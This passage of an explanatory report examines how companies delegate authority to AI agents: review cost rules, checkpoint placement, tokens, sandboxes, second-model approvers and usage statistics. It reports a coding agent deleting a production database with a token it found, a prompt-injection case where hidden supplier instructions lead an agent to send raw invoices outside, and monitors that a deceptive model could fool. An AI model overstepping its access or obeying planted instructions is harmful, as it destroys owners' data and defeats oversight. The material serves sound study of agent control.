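The agent's priorities also come partly from the company that trained its model. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls this "stacked delegation", in which a business delegates judgement to a system whose limits an outside vendor has set. He gave language models 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food plant was below the legal limit but rising, and the model had to recommend either continuing to monitor it or halting production. He then added pressure, such as imminent bankruptcy. Where Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had first favoured the cautious option, pressure reversed its recommendation in 67% of cases before Meta's final training and in 9% afterwards. The figure was 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and 2% for Anthropic's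 Claude Haiku 4.5.

The models were small and the prompts very short, and many owners would be glad to have an agent that doesn't relax food safety even when money is tight. Still, Aghion and Tirole suggest that a boss can bring a subordinate's preferences closer to her own through recruitment and training. A company that rents a model can choose the vendor but has little control over how the model is trained.

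Dessein's condition applies well to software, since the manager can still compare the likely mismatch with how much she doesn't know. His warning about vetoes is less relevant because an agent has no stake in getting its order through, although a model trained on people's approval may learn to propose what people tend to accept. The main drawback of a veto over software is therefore the time it takes the reviewer.

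### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a fraction p of the agent's orders are wrong and each wrong order costs L. Without review, the expected loss per order is p·L. A reviewer costs c per order and catches a fraction d of the wrong ones. With review, the company pays c and still loses p·(1 − d)·L on the errors that get through. Review is cheaper if

c + p·(1 − d)·L < p·L

which simplifies to

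p·d·L > c

A review is worth doing if the loss it is expected to prevent is larger than its cost. Suppose 1% of orders are wrong, a wrong order costs $2,000, and a review costs $3 for a few minutes of someone's time. A reviewer who catches half the errors prevents an average loss of $10 per order. One who catches a tenth prevents $2, which is less than the review costs.

| Per 1,000 orders | Reviewer catches 50% | Reviewer catches 10% |
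|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders | 10 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 5 | 1 |
| Loss prevented | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of review | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Net result | $7,000 saved | $1,000 wasted |

The agent and the order are the same in both columns, so a company cannot decide whether to require approval by looking only at the agent. In this case, a reviewer is worth having only if they catch at least 15% of errors, and experiments are needed to find out whether real reviewers do.

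The reviewer's value also falls as the agent improves. A reviewer who catches half the errors is no longer worth $3 once fewer than 0.3% of orders are wrong. If Athey and colleagues are right about effort, this happens sooner, because the reviewer checks less carefully when the agent is rarely wrong.

### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers also reject some correct orders. If the manager rejects 2% of them, and each rejection costs $200 in repeated work and late deliveries, reviewing an order costs about $4 more on average. The careful reviewer's net value falls from $7 to about $3 per order.

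Waiting for approval can also cause harm, but how much varies. If a company has eight days of pump seals left and its supplier delivers in four, an order can wait four days for approval without the company running out. With four days of stock left, each day of waiting means a day with no seals to ship. Some decisions, such as whether to block a card payment, come too fast for a person to review.

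Correlated errors are harder to deal with. If a faulty stock count causes ten wrong orders in one morning, the average loss may be the same as for ten separate mistakes, but the company has to cover $20,000 at once. A manager who reads the same faulty count will probably approve all ten. So d in the rule has to be the reviewer's catch rate on the mistakes this agent makes, which may be much lower than on mistakes in general. A second AI as reviewer has the same problem if it runs on the same model. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on too few different delegates makes failures more correlated and could let them cascade.

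Errors can also repeat until someone notices. If each of the forty overpriced orders should have cost $500, one of them wastes $100, but a check that catches the first saves $4,000. Darapaneni and colleagues build this into a formula for the cost per action of an agent that takes a share a of its actions without review:

T(a) = c·(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + β·a)

Here h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. With β at 1.5, the company minimizes its total cost by reviewing about a fifth of actions when h is a little under a third of the review cost, and nearly all of them when h is 80% of the review cost.

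Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated these parameters, so the shape of the curve matters more than the numbers. They also treat every reviewed action as harmless in their formula. With the figures in the table, h is $20 and a review costs $3, so following the formula would mean reviewing every order, even if the reviewer is the person who catches only a tenth of the errors.

### Stakes, undoing and checking

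Tomašev and colleagues list the features of a task that should affect how an organisation delegates it. Three of them fit directly into the rule.

Criticality (how important the task is and how severe a failure would be) determines L. An order for fire-pump seals may have the same price and error rate as one for garden-pump seals, but a much larger L.

L also depends on whether an order can be reversed. Suppose the supplier accepts cancellations for $50, and someone notices 80% of wrong orders in time. The average loss from a wrong order then falls from $2,000 to $440. Even the reviewer who catches half the errors is now worth only $2.20 per order, so the company should let the agent order and focus on noticing mistakes quickly. If nobody checks orders before the goods ship, L stays at $2,000.

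Verifiability, or how easily someone can check a result, affects both d and c. A program that compares each part number and quantity with past orders might cost a cent and catch 30% of errors, which makes it worth $6 per order. The program will tend to catch the obvious mistakes that the manager would have caught herself, so she may find a smaller share of the rest. Her review is worth $7 per order if she still catches half of the remaining errors, but only $2.80 if she catches a fifth, in which case the company should drop it.

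For tasks that are hard to verify, Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition". The delegator hands over a piece of work only if there is a precise way to check the result, and otherwise splits it into smaller pieces until there is. "Choose a good supplier" might become three tests: delivery within eight days, a price within 10% of the last order, and a supplier on the approved list. These tests are sensible for purchasing, but an order can pass all three and still be a mistake, perhaps because the customer who uses the seals is about to close. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that for short, low-stakes and predictable tasks, splitting the work and setting up contracts and checks can take more effort than the task justifies.

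### Letting authority follow performance

The rule needs a value for p, which nobody knows when an agent starts work. Even 1,000 orders without an error show only that the error rate is probably below about 0.3%. That is reassuring if a mistake costs $2,000. But if a mistake could cost $1 million, the expected loss could still be as high as $3,000 per order, and a $3 review would be well worth paying for.

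A company can start with a guess and revise it as results come in, which is the Bayesian approach to statistics. Suppose it guesses an error rate of 5% and gives that guess the weight of 20 past orders with one error. At that rate, a review that catches half the errors is worth $50 per order. After 200 real orders with one error, the estimate is 2 out of 220, or 0.9%, and the review is worth about $9. After another 1,000 orders with no errors, the estimate is 0.16%, the review is worth about $1.60, and the agent can stop asking.

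The weak point is the count of errors. If reviewers catch a tenth of the mistakes and nobody else notices the rest, there may be ten errors for every one recorded. If the company stops reviewing, it stops learning how often the software is wrong, so it should keep checking a random sample of decisions. It should also return to a cautious guess of the error rate when the vendor changes the model.

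Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, develops a much more elaborate policy of this kind. An organisation has an AI's recommendation and a recommendation from a method it has already validated, and it acts on a weighted average of the two. If the agent suggests 900 seals and the old reorder rule suggests 600, a weight of 0.5 on the AI gives an order of 750. The policy sets the weight again for each decision:

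1. It uses the latest evidence to update the probabilities of the possible states of the world, such as high or low demand.
2. It calculates a "Belief-at-Risk" score by multiplying three things: how uncertain these probabilities are, one plus a measure of how sharply they have just changed, and how costly the likely states would be.
3. It chooses the weight with the best expected result, now and later, after subtracting penalties for risk, for departing from the validated method and for the cost of intervening. One penalty is the Belief-at-Risk score times the AI's weight, so uncertainty counts against the AI only as far as the organisation relies on it.

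Dixon tested the policy on investment decisions, in simulations and on historical market data with stored AI recommendations. In the historical test, the AI's weight rose from 0.262 to 0.761 as he improved the quality of its evidence. When he changed only the confidence that the AI reported, the weight stayed the same. This is sensible, since models are often confident when they are wrong, but it follows from the design, because reported confidence alone does not affect the calculated best weight.

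Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler ones. The policy scored best when the AI was unstable, improving or good, while a rule that pulled decisions strongly towards the validated method did best when the AI was always poor. The policy is designed to pursue much the same goals that the score measures, so the investment results are more informative. In simulations where the AI broke down, the policy's worst fall in portfolio value was 12.5%, against 34.8% for following the AI alone. When the AI was excellent throughout, the policy earned 6.1% a year, against 8.9% for the AI alone.

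The historical test is less encouraging, because the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08 as the AI's evidence improved and its weight rose. Dixon has not tried the policy in a working organisation. It also suits quantities better than choices, because a company cannot average two suppliers the way it can average 600 and 900 seals.

### Where to put checks inside a long task

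An agent may take dozens of steps before it produces anything for the user to approve. If it makes a mistake at step 3 and the user checks only at the end, the agent may have to redo every later step. If the user checks every step, the agent saves them little work.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people use three commercial agents for tasks such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end. Some agents let users take over at any time, but most participants said this left them unsure when to look. The agents paused by themselves when they lacked something like a password, but not to ask whether their work so far was right.

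Most participants dealt with errors in the same order:

1. **Confirm.** The user checks whether the result looks right.
2. **Diagnose.** If it does not, the user goes through the steps from the beginning until they find the first wrong one.
3. **Correct.** The user tells the agent what to do differently.
4. **Redo.** The agent repeats the work from the wrong step onwards.

Zhou and colleagues turned this into a model that places checks to minimise the expected time to a correct result. The model assumes that results are clearly right or wrong, that users don't know the task well enough to go straight to the error, that a mistake spoils the steps after it, and that everything before a confirmed step is correct.

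Suppose four steps have passed since the last check, and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. The chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The chance that the first error is at step 1 is 10%, the chance that it is at step 2 is 9%, and so on. If it is at step 2, the user inspects two steps and the agent redoes three. The model multiplies the time for each possibility by its probability and adds up the results. It then adds the time for the check and the shortest expected time for the rest of the task. It repeats this calculation for every possible position of the next check, working backwards from the end of the task so that the best plan for the remaining steps has already been calculated. The steps can have different error rates, and the model can recalculate the schedule if the agent changes its plan.

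In a test of the model, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Each person did each kind of task once with checks where the model put them and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54%. Time fell by 17% on shopping, 16% on the game and 7% on image editing. Thirty-nine people (81%) preferred the model's checks, and seven preferred the single check at the end.

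The extra checks cut the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. In a 12-step task with an error at step 3, a check after step 4 lets the agent redo two steps instead of ten. If the error is at step 11, the earlier checks find nothing, and the agent would have had little to redo even without them. People also spent 38% less time on each check, since they had fewer steps to think about.

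The result probably overstates what users would save with a better agent. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error. Zhou and colleagues chose error rates at which an agent would finish only about a third of these tasks correctly, in line with the benchmarks they cite, but by late 2026 the best agents often complete far longer tasks. At 99.5% accuracy per step, an agent would complete 12 steps without an error 94% of the time, and most extra checks would find nothing. The model would then schedule fewer checks. The experiment also compared its checks only with a single check at the end. It supports checking partway through, but simply checking every four steps might have worked as well for the participants.

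People wanted more checks on important tasks, which fits the review rule, since a higher L makes a check more valuable. But they also wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed easy, such as filling a shopping cart, underestimating how often the agents failed at them.

The model's biggest gap is that it counts only time. It assumes that the agent can always redo a wrong step, which is true of a shopping cart but not of a payment or a deleted file. Zhou and colleagues leave compulsory checks on high-stakes actions to future work, but the review rule can fill much of this gap. Suppose the warehouse agent takes ten steps to prepare an order, each 99% reliable, and an error at any step spoils the order. The chance of a wrong order, p, is then almost 10%, or nearly ten times the error rate of a single step. With a loss of $2,000 and a reviewer who catches half the errors, a check just before the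 agent submits the order is worth about $96. A minute after submission, the same check can save only what the supplier's cancellation terms let the buyer recover.

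## How is an agent's authority limited in software?

A check just before an agent submits an order is useful only if the agent cannot skip it. Suppose the warehouse agent compares its suppliers and proposes buying 600 pump seals from the faster one for €4,200. The company can apply several limits before the order reaches the supplier, and most of them are ordinary software that predates AI agents.

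### Instructions, plans and credentials

The easiest limit to write is an instruction in the prompt, such as "never spend more than €5,000". It influences what the model proposes but does not block any action. In the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic explains that the program around the model enforces the permission rules, and that instructions in a prompt "don't change what Claude Code allows". *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds that plain language is too vague to serve as the only limit, since "sensitive data" may mean different things in different contexts. The paper proposes that people still write limits in plain language, but that a model translate these into formal rules, a person review the rules, and ordinary software enforce them.

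The agent's plan also affects how much authority it needs. It could work out the quantity on the company's own computers, or it could send two years of sales records to an outside forecasting service. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that an agent should first look for an adequate plan that needs only the permissions it already has. The usual advice is to grant only the permissions a plan requires, but this doesn't help if the plan is needlessly intrusive. It would still allow the agent to share the sales records, because the outside service requires them.

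To place the order, the agent needs a credential, often a token, which is a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission. A good token for this job would cover orders for existing parts but not changes to a supplier's bank details. The model doesn't need access to the token. In some designs that Zhou and Zhang survey, a separate program holds the credentials and carries out only the operation the user approved. South and colleagues similarly advise against giving an agent a credit card number and telling it to stick to a budget. It's safer to store the card with the booking service, which can enforce a spending limit.

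A genuine credential can still permit more than the company authorised. If the manager approves "existing parts, approved suppliers, up to €5,000" but the credential records only "may place orders", the ordering system will accept orders that break all three limits. To avoid this, Zhou and Zhang require that the controls allow only effects that the approved policy permits. Either the ordering system has to check the missing limits, or another program has to check them before the request reaches it.

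### Rules and spending caps

Agent software commonly sorts proposed actions into those it allows, those that need a person's approval and those it blocks. OpenAI (2026) describes how its own staff use Codex under this arrangement. Codex can view proposed code changes without approval, while certain dangerous commands need approval or are blocked. Administrators also set some requirements that users cannot override.

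Such rules are fast and predictable, but they match the form of an action better than its effect. A rule that lets the agent run any Python script also lets it do anything a script can do. And if the tool that fetches supplier quotes starts forwarding stock levels to another company, the old rule still lets it run because its name hasn't changed. Zhou and Zhang suggest attaching to each tool a description of what data it sends, who receives the data and what the tool changes, so that software can compare these effects with the policy. Somebody would have to keep the descriptions accurate, which seems hard for a company with hundreds of tools.

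A cap of €5,000 per order allows the €4,200 order, but it also allows nine more like it. The company therefore also needs a cap on the total, which is harder to enforce when agents share it. Suppose the agent may buy 600 seals and passes the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy 600. Both can obey their limits and still buy 1,200 seals between them. To prevent this, the software has to reserve part of the shared limit before each purchase. It must check what is left and make the reservation in one indivisible step, or both agents could reserve the same 600.

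Retries can also cause an agent to exceed a cap. If the supplier's system doesn't answer, the order may or may not have gone through. The standard solution is to use the same identifier for every attempt at the order, so that the supplier can ignore duplicates. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change its plan when it gets no answer. It might split the order between two suppliers, and these new orders would not carry the old identifier. Until someone finds out what happened to the first order, the software should count those 600 seals as bought.

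### Isolation, approval and logs

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent's actions can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with no network access, and on a user's own machine the operating system typically confines it to the current project. OpenAI's staff use a looser version that allows expected internet destinations, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The warehouse agent could run in a sandbox that allows access only to the stock database, the ordering system and the suppliers' quote pages. This would stop it from sending the customer list to a stranger, but not from ordering 6,000 seals instead of 600, because the order goes to a permitted destination.

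The manager could catch the extra zero when approving the order, if she sees the real quantity. The approval request should therefore show the exact order the software will send, not the agent's summary of it. If the agent changes the quantity after she approves, the software should require a new approval.

Ordinary security logs show that a program started or a file changed, but OpenAI found that they do not show why an agent did it. Its Codex logs also include the user's request, approval decisions, tool results and any blocked network requests. A log cannot stop an order, but it can help the manager work out whether a wrong order came from her instruction, a faulty stock count or the model.

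### Revoking access and undoing an action

If something looks wrong, the manager can revoke the agent's token. Zhou and Zhang show that the effect depends on how far the action has gone. The agent cannot place any more orders, but the order it has already submitted still stands. Revoking access to the sales records prevents further reading but does not delete existing copies.

Some services let users undo an action by delaying its effect. For example, a cloud provider can mark a database as deleted, hide it, and erase it two days later. The database appears to be deleted immediately, but a mistaken deletion can be reversed until the data is erased.

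### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live customer data when several of these limits were missing at once. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to 24 April 2026. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) when it deleted the production database, which customers were using. A single request to the cloud provider, Railway, wiped the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted by the company's founder, Jer Crane, as lifeof_jer. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted 30 hours.

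The agent had found a Railway token on the user's machine. Crane writes, in the copy of his post on Readwise, that PocketOS had created the token for routine work on web domains and would never have stored it if they had known that it could delete production data. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project, but Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

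Railway already delayed deletions made on its website, giving people 48 hours to change their mind after deleting a volume (a unit of storage). But when a program sent the same command through Railway's API, the interface for software, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April, and a staff member explained in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* thread that the 48-hour window applied only to the website.

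At first, Crane believed his newest recoverable backup was three months old, but Railway kept separate disaster backups and recovered the data. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by software.

When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had violated. A model's account of its own behaviour is a poor guide to why it acted, but the list illustrates how little written rules restrain an agent that holds a powerful token. Limiting the token to web domains would have prevented the deletion, as would a sandbox that hid the token. The 48-hour delay would have made the deletion easy to reverse, and none of these measures requires a better model.

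A fixed set of tools limits what an agent can do, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in claiming that with Railway's own tools for agents "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

### A second model as the approver

Asking a person to approve every risky action causes approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the requests because most are harmless. Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model handle many of these requests. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

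Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a proposed action moves through the checks:

1. **Fixed rules.** The user's own rules apply first. Auto mode ignores any "allow" rule so broad that it would let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. **Safe actions.** Reading files and editing files inside the project need no review, since the user can inspect and reverse the edits later.
3. **Quick check.** A second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, looks at everything else before it runs. It first answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block if in doubt.
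4. **Slower check.** If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the same action again and reasons through it. This lets through many harmless actions that the quick check would have stopped, along with a few more dangerous ones.

If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not read the agent's explanations, which could sway its decision, or the tools' results, where an attacker might have planted instructions. However, leaving out the results can also hide relevant facts. If a similar classifier reviewed the seal order, it would not have the usual supplier's ten-day quote, so it could not check whether the agent had a good reason to pay more.

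Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes "hard deny" rules, which block certain categories of action in auto mode whatever the user requests. The built-in rule covers sending code, secrets or other private data to outsiders, and a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add other categories to the hard deny rules. "Soft deny" rules cover actions such as putting new code into production, and a specific request can override them. For example, the agent may overwrite a project's shared history if the user explicitly tells it to, but not if the user only says "clean up the repo". Under a similar rule, a purchasing agent could buy from a new supplier if the user named that supplier, but not if told only to "sort out the seals".

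Auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Any allowed action resets the first count but not the second. Claude Code used to end an unattended run when it reached either limit, but Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now states that the agent keeps working without running the blocked action. An agent working overnight may therefore go well past twenty blocks without anyone taking control.

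In OpenAI's Auto-review, Codex acts freely inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews only its requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

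| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the second model reviews | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or other set limits |
| What it sees | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | These, plus tool results and the agent's visible updates |
| When it stops the agent | Three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | Three denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within one turn |
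| How a user can overrule it | Approve the action manually, or leave auto mode if a hard rule applies | Approve that exact action for one retry, which the reviewer can still deny |

Claude Code's limit of 20 counts blocks over a whole session, while Codex's limit of 10 counts denials in the last 50 reviews. If the second model blocks one action in fifty, a Claude Code session reaches its limit after about 1,000 reviewed actions, even if nothing unusual has happened. Codex would average one denial in its last 50 reviews and would rarely stop. Any long enough Claude Code session with occasional blocks therefore comes back to a person, while Codex stops when there is a burst of denials.

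Auto-review has access to more context, which helps it judge whether an action makes sense but also exposes it to misleading text in tool results. Trębacz and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that hid its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee, though Anthropic reports that its classifier catches far more dangerous commands than people do.

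### When an agent passes work to another agent

If the warehouse agent asks a second agent to negotiate the price of the seals, the second agent needs permission to request quotes for one part from two suppliers, perhaps until six o'clock, but not to order anything. Authority should shrink in this way at each handover. Zhou and Zhang describe tokens that use cryptography to stop any later delegation from expanding the original permissions.

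The supplier, meanwhile, has to know whose agent it is dealing with. South and colleagues propose three linked tokens, based on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that websites already use for logins and for sharing access between services:

- A **user token** identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- An **agent token** identifies the agent and can list its abilities and limits.
- A **delegation token** states what this agent may do for this person. It refers to the other two tokens, carries the person's digital signature, and should give an expiry time or a way to check whether the person has revoked it.

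The manager first logs in with an identity provider, a service that confirms her identity, then registers the agent there and signs the delegation token. When the agent places an order, the supplier checks that the three tokens belong together, that the signature is genuine and that the order is within the stated limits. The delegation token can include an address where the supplier can record what the agent did.

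A valid chain of tokens proves that each party had the authority it passed on, but not that the manager wanted the particular task at the end of the chain. The same problem arises in Claude Code when one agent starts another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so anything in it would look authorised. In auto mode, a classifier therefore checks the task before the handover, while the user's original request is still visible for comparison. When the second agent finishes, the classifier also reviews everything it did, in case something it read misled it. If the classifier finds a problem then, it attaches a warning to the results but does not withhold them.

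Tomašev and colleagues worry about longer chains of delegation, in which each agent carries out any request that does not break an obvious rule. A small misunderstanding at the start can then pass through the whole chain. They want agents to challenge an ambiguous request or ask a person to confirm it, even when it seems technically safe. This would help, but an agent that challenged every vague instruction would bring back the interruptions that delegation was supposed to remove.

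Revoking authority along a chain also requires a rule for shared agents. Suppose the negotiating agent also works for the company's gasket buyer. One system in Zhou and Zhang's survey lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent line of authority remains. The seal manager could then withdraw her permission without stopping the gasket negotiations.

### Authority that depends on current evidence

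A token normally stays valid until it expires or somebody revokes it, even if the reasons for granting it no longer hold. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes tying an agent's authority to the evidence that justified it. The owner sets a fixed upper limit, and the software works out the agent's current authority within that limit from the owner's policy and from evidence such as test results. The evidence must be valid and apply to present conditions.

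Suppose the company tested its agent during normal trading and lets it place orders of up to €5,000. A port strike then triples delivery times. The test results are still genuine, but they show little about how the agent copes with a strike, so the software might limit it to recommendations. The software could restore the agent's authority once the strike ended or the agent passed new tests, but never beyond the ceiling.

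An agent's authority can change while an order is waiting in a queue, so each approval carries the version number of the authority under which the software issued it. If the authority changes from version 41 to version 42 before the order goes out, the last checkpoint rejects the old approval, and the agent has to apply again. A system that checked only when the order entered the queue would let the order through.

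The evidence for the proposal comes from software tests in one area, trading, with a simulated broker. In these tests, the program narrowed and restored authority and rejected outdated orders as its designer intended. In a real company, it would be harder to decide in advance which conditions each test result depends on. For example, if nobody lists port strikes as relevant, the agent's authority stays at €5,000 during a strike.

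### Approving the consequence

An approval request usually shows only the next step, which may look fine even if the whole sequence does not. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles supplier invoices. The user wants it to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and recipient are permitted and the file name is ordinary, so the user has little reason to refuse.

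Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file's contents came from, without relying on what the agent reports. Its approval screen shows the user's original restriction, the exact action and the combined effect, for example that a file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the records that support this description.

Eighty volunteers tested four approval screens, with 20 people on each. Every person judged 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

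| Approval screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact action, original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising them by consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference from the full log was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Organising the facts made no difference when the violation depended on a link across several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such actions on each screen. Half the actions were unsafe, so the reviewers were expecting trouble. A manager who sees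 one bad order in a hundred might read the screen much less carefully.

The monitor had a larger effect when it blocked actions by itself. In simulated tasks under attack, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 52 of 120 runs without the monitor and in 6 of 120 with it. The agent completed 104 of 120 legitimate tasks without the monitor and 100 with it. But these results assume a complete record of the agent's actions. When the record had gaps, the monitor often could not classify an action as safe or unsafe. It blocked those actions too, so agents completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending such uncertain cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. In the warehouse, the software would then block clear violations by itself, and the manager would see the few orders it could not classify.

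## How much authority have people handed over so far?

Few companies publish how much their AI agents do without approval, so the most detailed figures come from firms that sell the agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on Claude Code, where researchers could follow whole sessions, and on a sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' own agents made through Anthropic's API. The researchers could not reliably link the API calls into sessions, so they looked at each call separately. For privacy reasons they could not read the underlying conversations, and Claude did the classifying.

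### How long agents work alone

In Claude Code, a turn starts when the agent begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It has since fallen a little, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February, or because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

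Someone who runs thirty turns a day would see a turn this long about once a month. The near-doubling is real but describes the rarest and most ambitious uses.

Turn length is also a poor measure of authority. A faster model, or an agent that splits the work among helpers, finishes the same job sooner, so turns can get shorter while people hand over more authority. In the warehouse, an agent could spend forty minutes comparing catalogues and change nothing, or place a €50,000 order in two seconds.

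The size of the tasks people delegate is a better guide to how much authority they have handed over. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* estimates that in May 2026, more than 70% of people using Codex gave it a task that would take a person over an hour. Because this figure counts users rather than tasks, it doesn't show how often they delegated tasks this long. It also doesn't show whether they checked the results.

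### Approving less and interrupting more

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People who had run fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among people who had run 750.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic explains that beginners check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something goes wrong. In the terms used earlier, users move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop" as they gain experience.

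This seems plausible, but the figures fit other explanations too. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. People who never trusted the agent may also have given up long before their 750th session, and their leaving would account for part of the rise in auto-approval. Some interruptions are also not supervision. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

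The agent also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Claude sorted the reasons for these stops, and the most common were:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to ask for missing passwords or access (12%)
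- to get approval before acting (11%)

Approval accounts for only about one in nine of the agent's stops. An agent that offers a choice of approaches treats the user more like a consultant, which can give the user real influence even with approvals turned off. That influence depends on the agent asking at the right moments, and Anthropic does not know whether it does.

Among customers' own agents, 80% of tool calls appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. That share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds. When it checked a sample of Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for example when an agent was moderating a message that a person had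 written. The figures could also be too low, because a customer may review the agent's work later in software that Anthropic cannot observe.

Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer, but the share of tasks that include such an action could be much higher. An agent buying pump seals might check stock, request quotes and compare prices many times before it places one order. If tasks took 125 calls on average, every task could include one irreversible call and the share of calls would still be 0.8%.

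### Permission settings and the new default

By June 2026, many users were letting coding agents run shell commands without asking for approval each time. Agents use these typed instructions to run programs and change or delete files. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

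Almost half of active command-line users (49.5%) had also written a rule that lets certain shell commands through without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which in practice is much the same. It is unclear from the wording whether these are percentages of all users, in which case nearly half had in effect stopped approving commands, or of users with a rule, in which case about a quarter of all users had.

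When prompts did appear, users approved 97% of them. Most probably concerned harmless commands, although in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most people approved a dangerous one too. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. They seem to have looked more closely at the agent's overall plan than at its individual steps.

Anthropic has since started applying auto mode to people who never change their settings. It made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August, and on 22 October it announced that, from the following week, the same would be true for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers would get notice before the change reached them.

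As a result, approval rates from before and after August measure different things. In the February study, people whose agents ran without approvals had chosen that. New users now get automated review by default and have to change a setting to approve each action by hand. Some of the authority has also gone to the reviewing model. A single rate of "autonomous" sessions would hide this by counting sessions under automated review together with sessions that had no checks.

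### Who decides what

None of these figures show who made the choices that shaped the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) addresses this with about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session and worked through it in three steps:

1. **List.** It listed all the meaningful decisions in the session.
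2. **Sort.** It labelled each one as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).
3. **Attribute.** It credited each decision to the user or to Claude.

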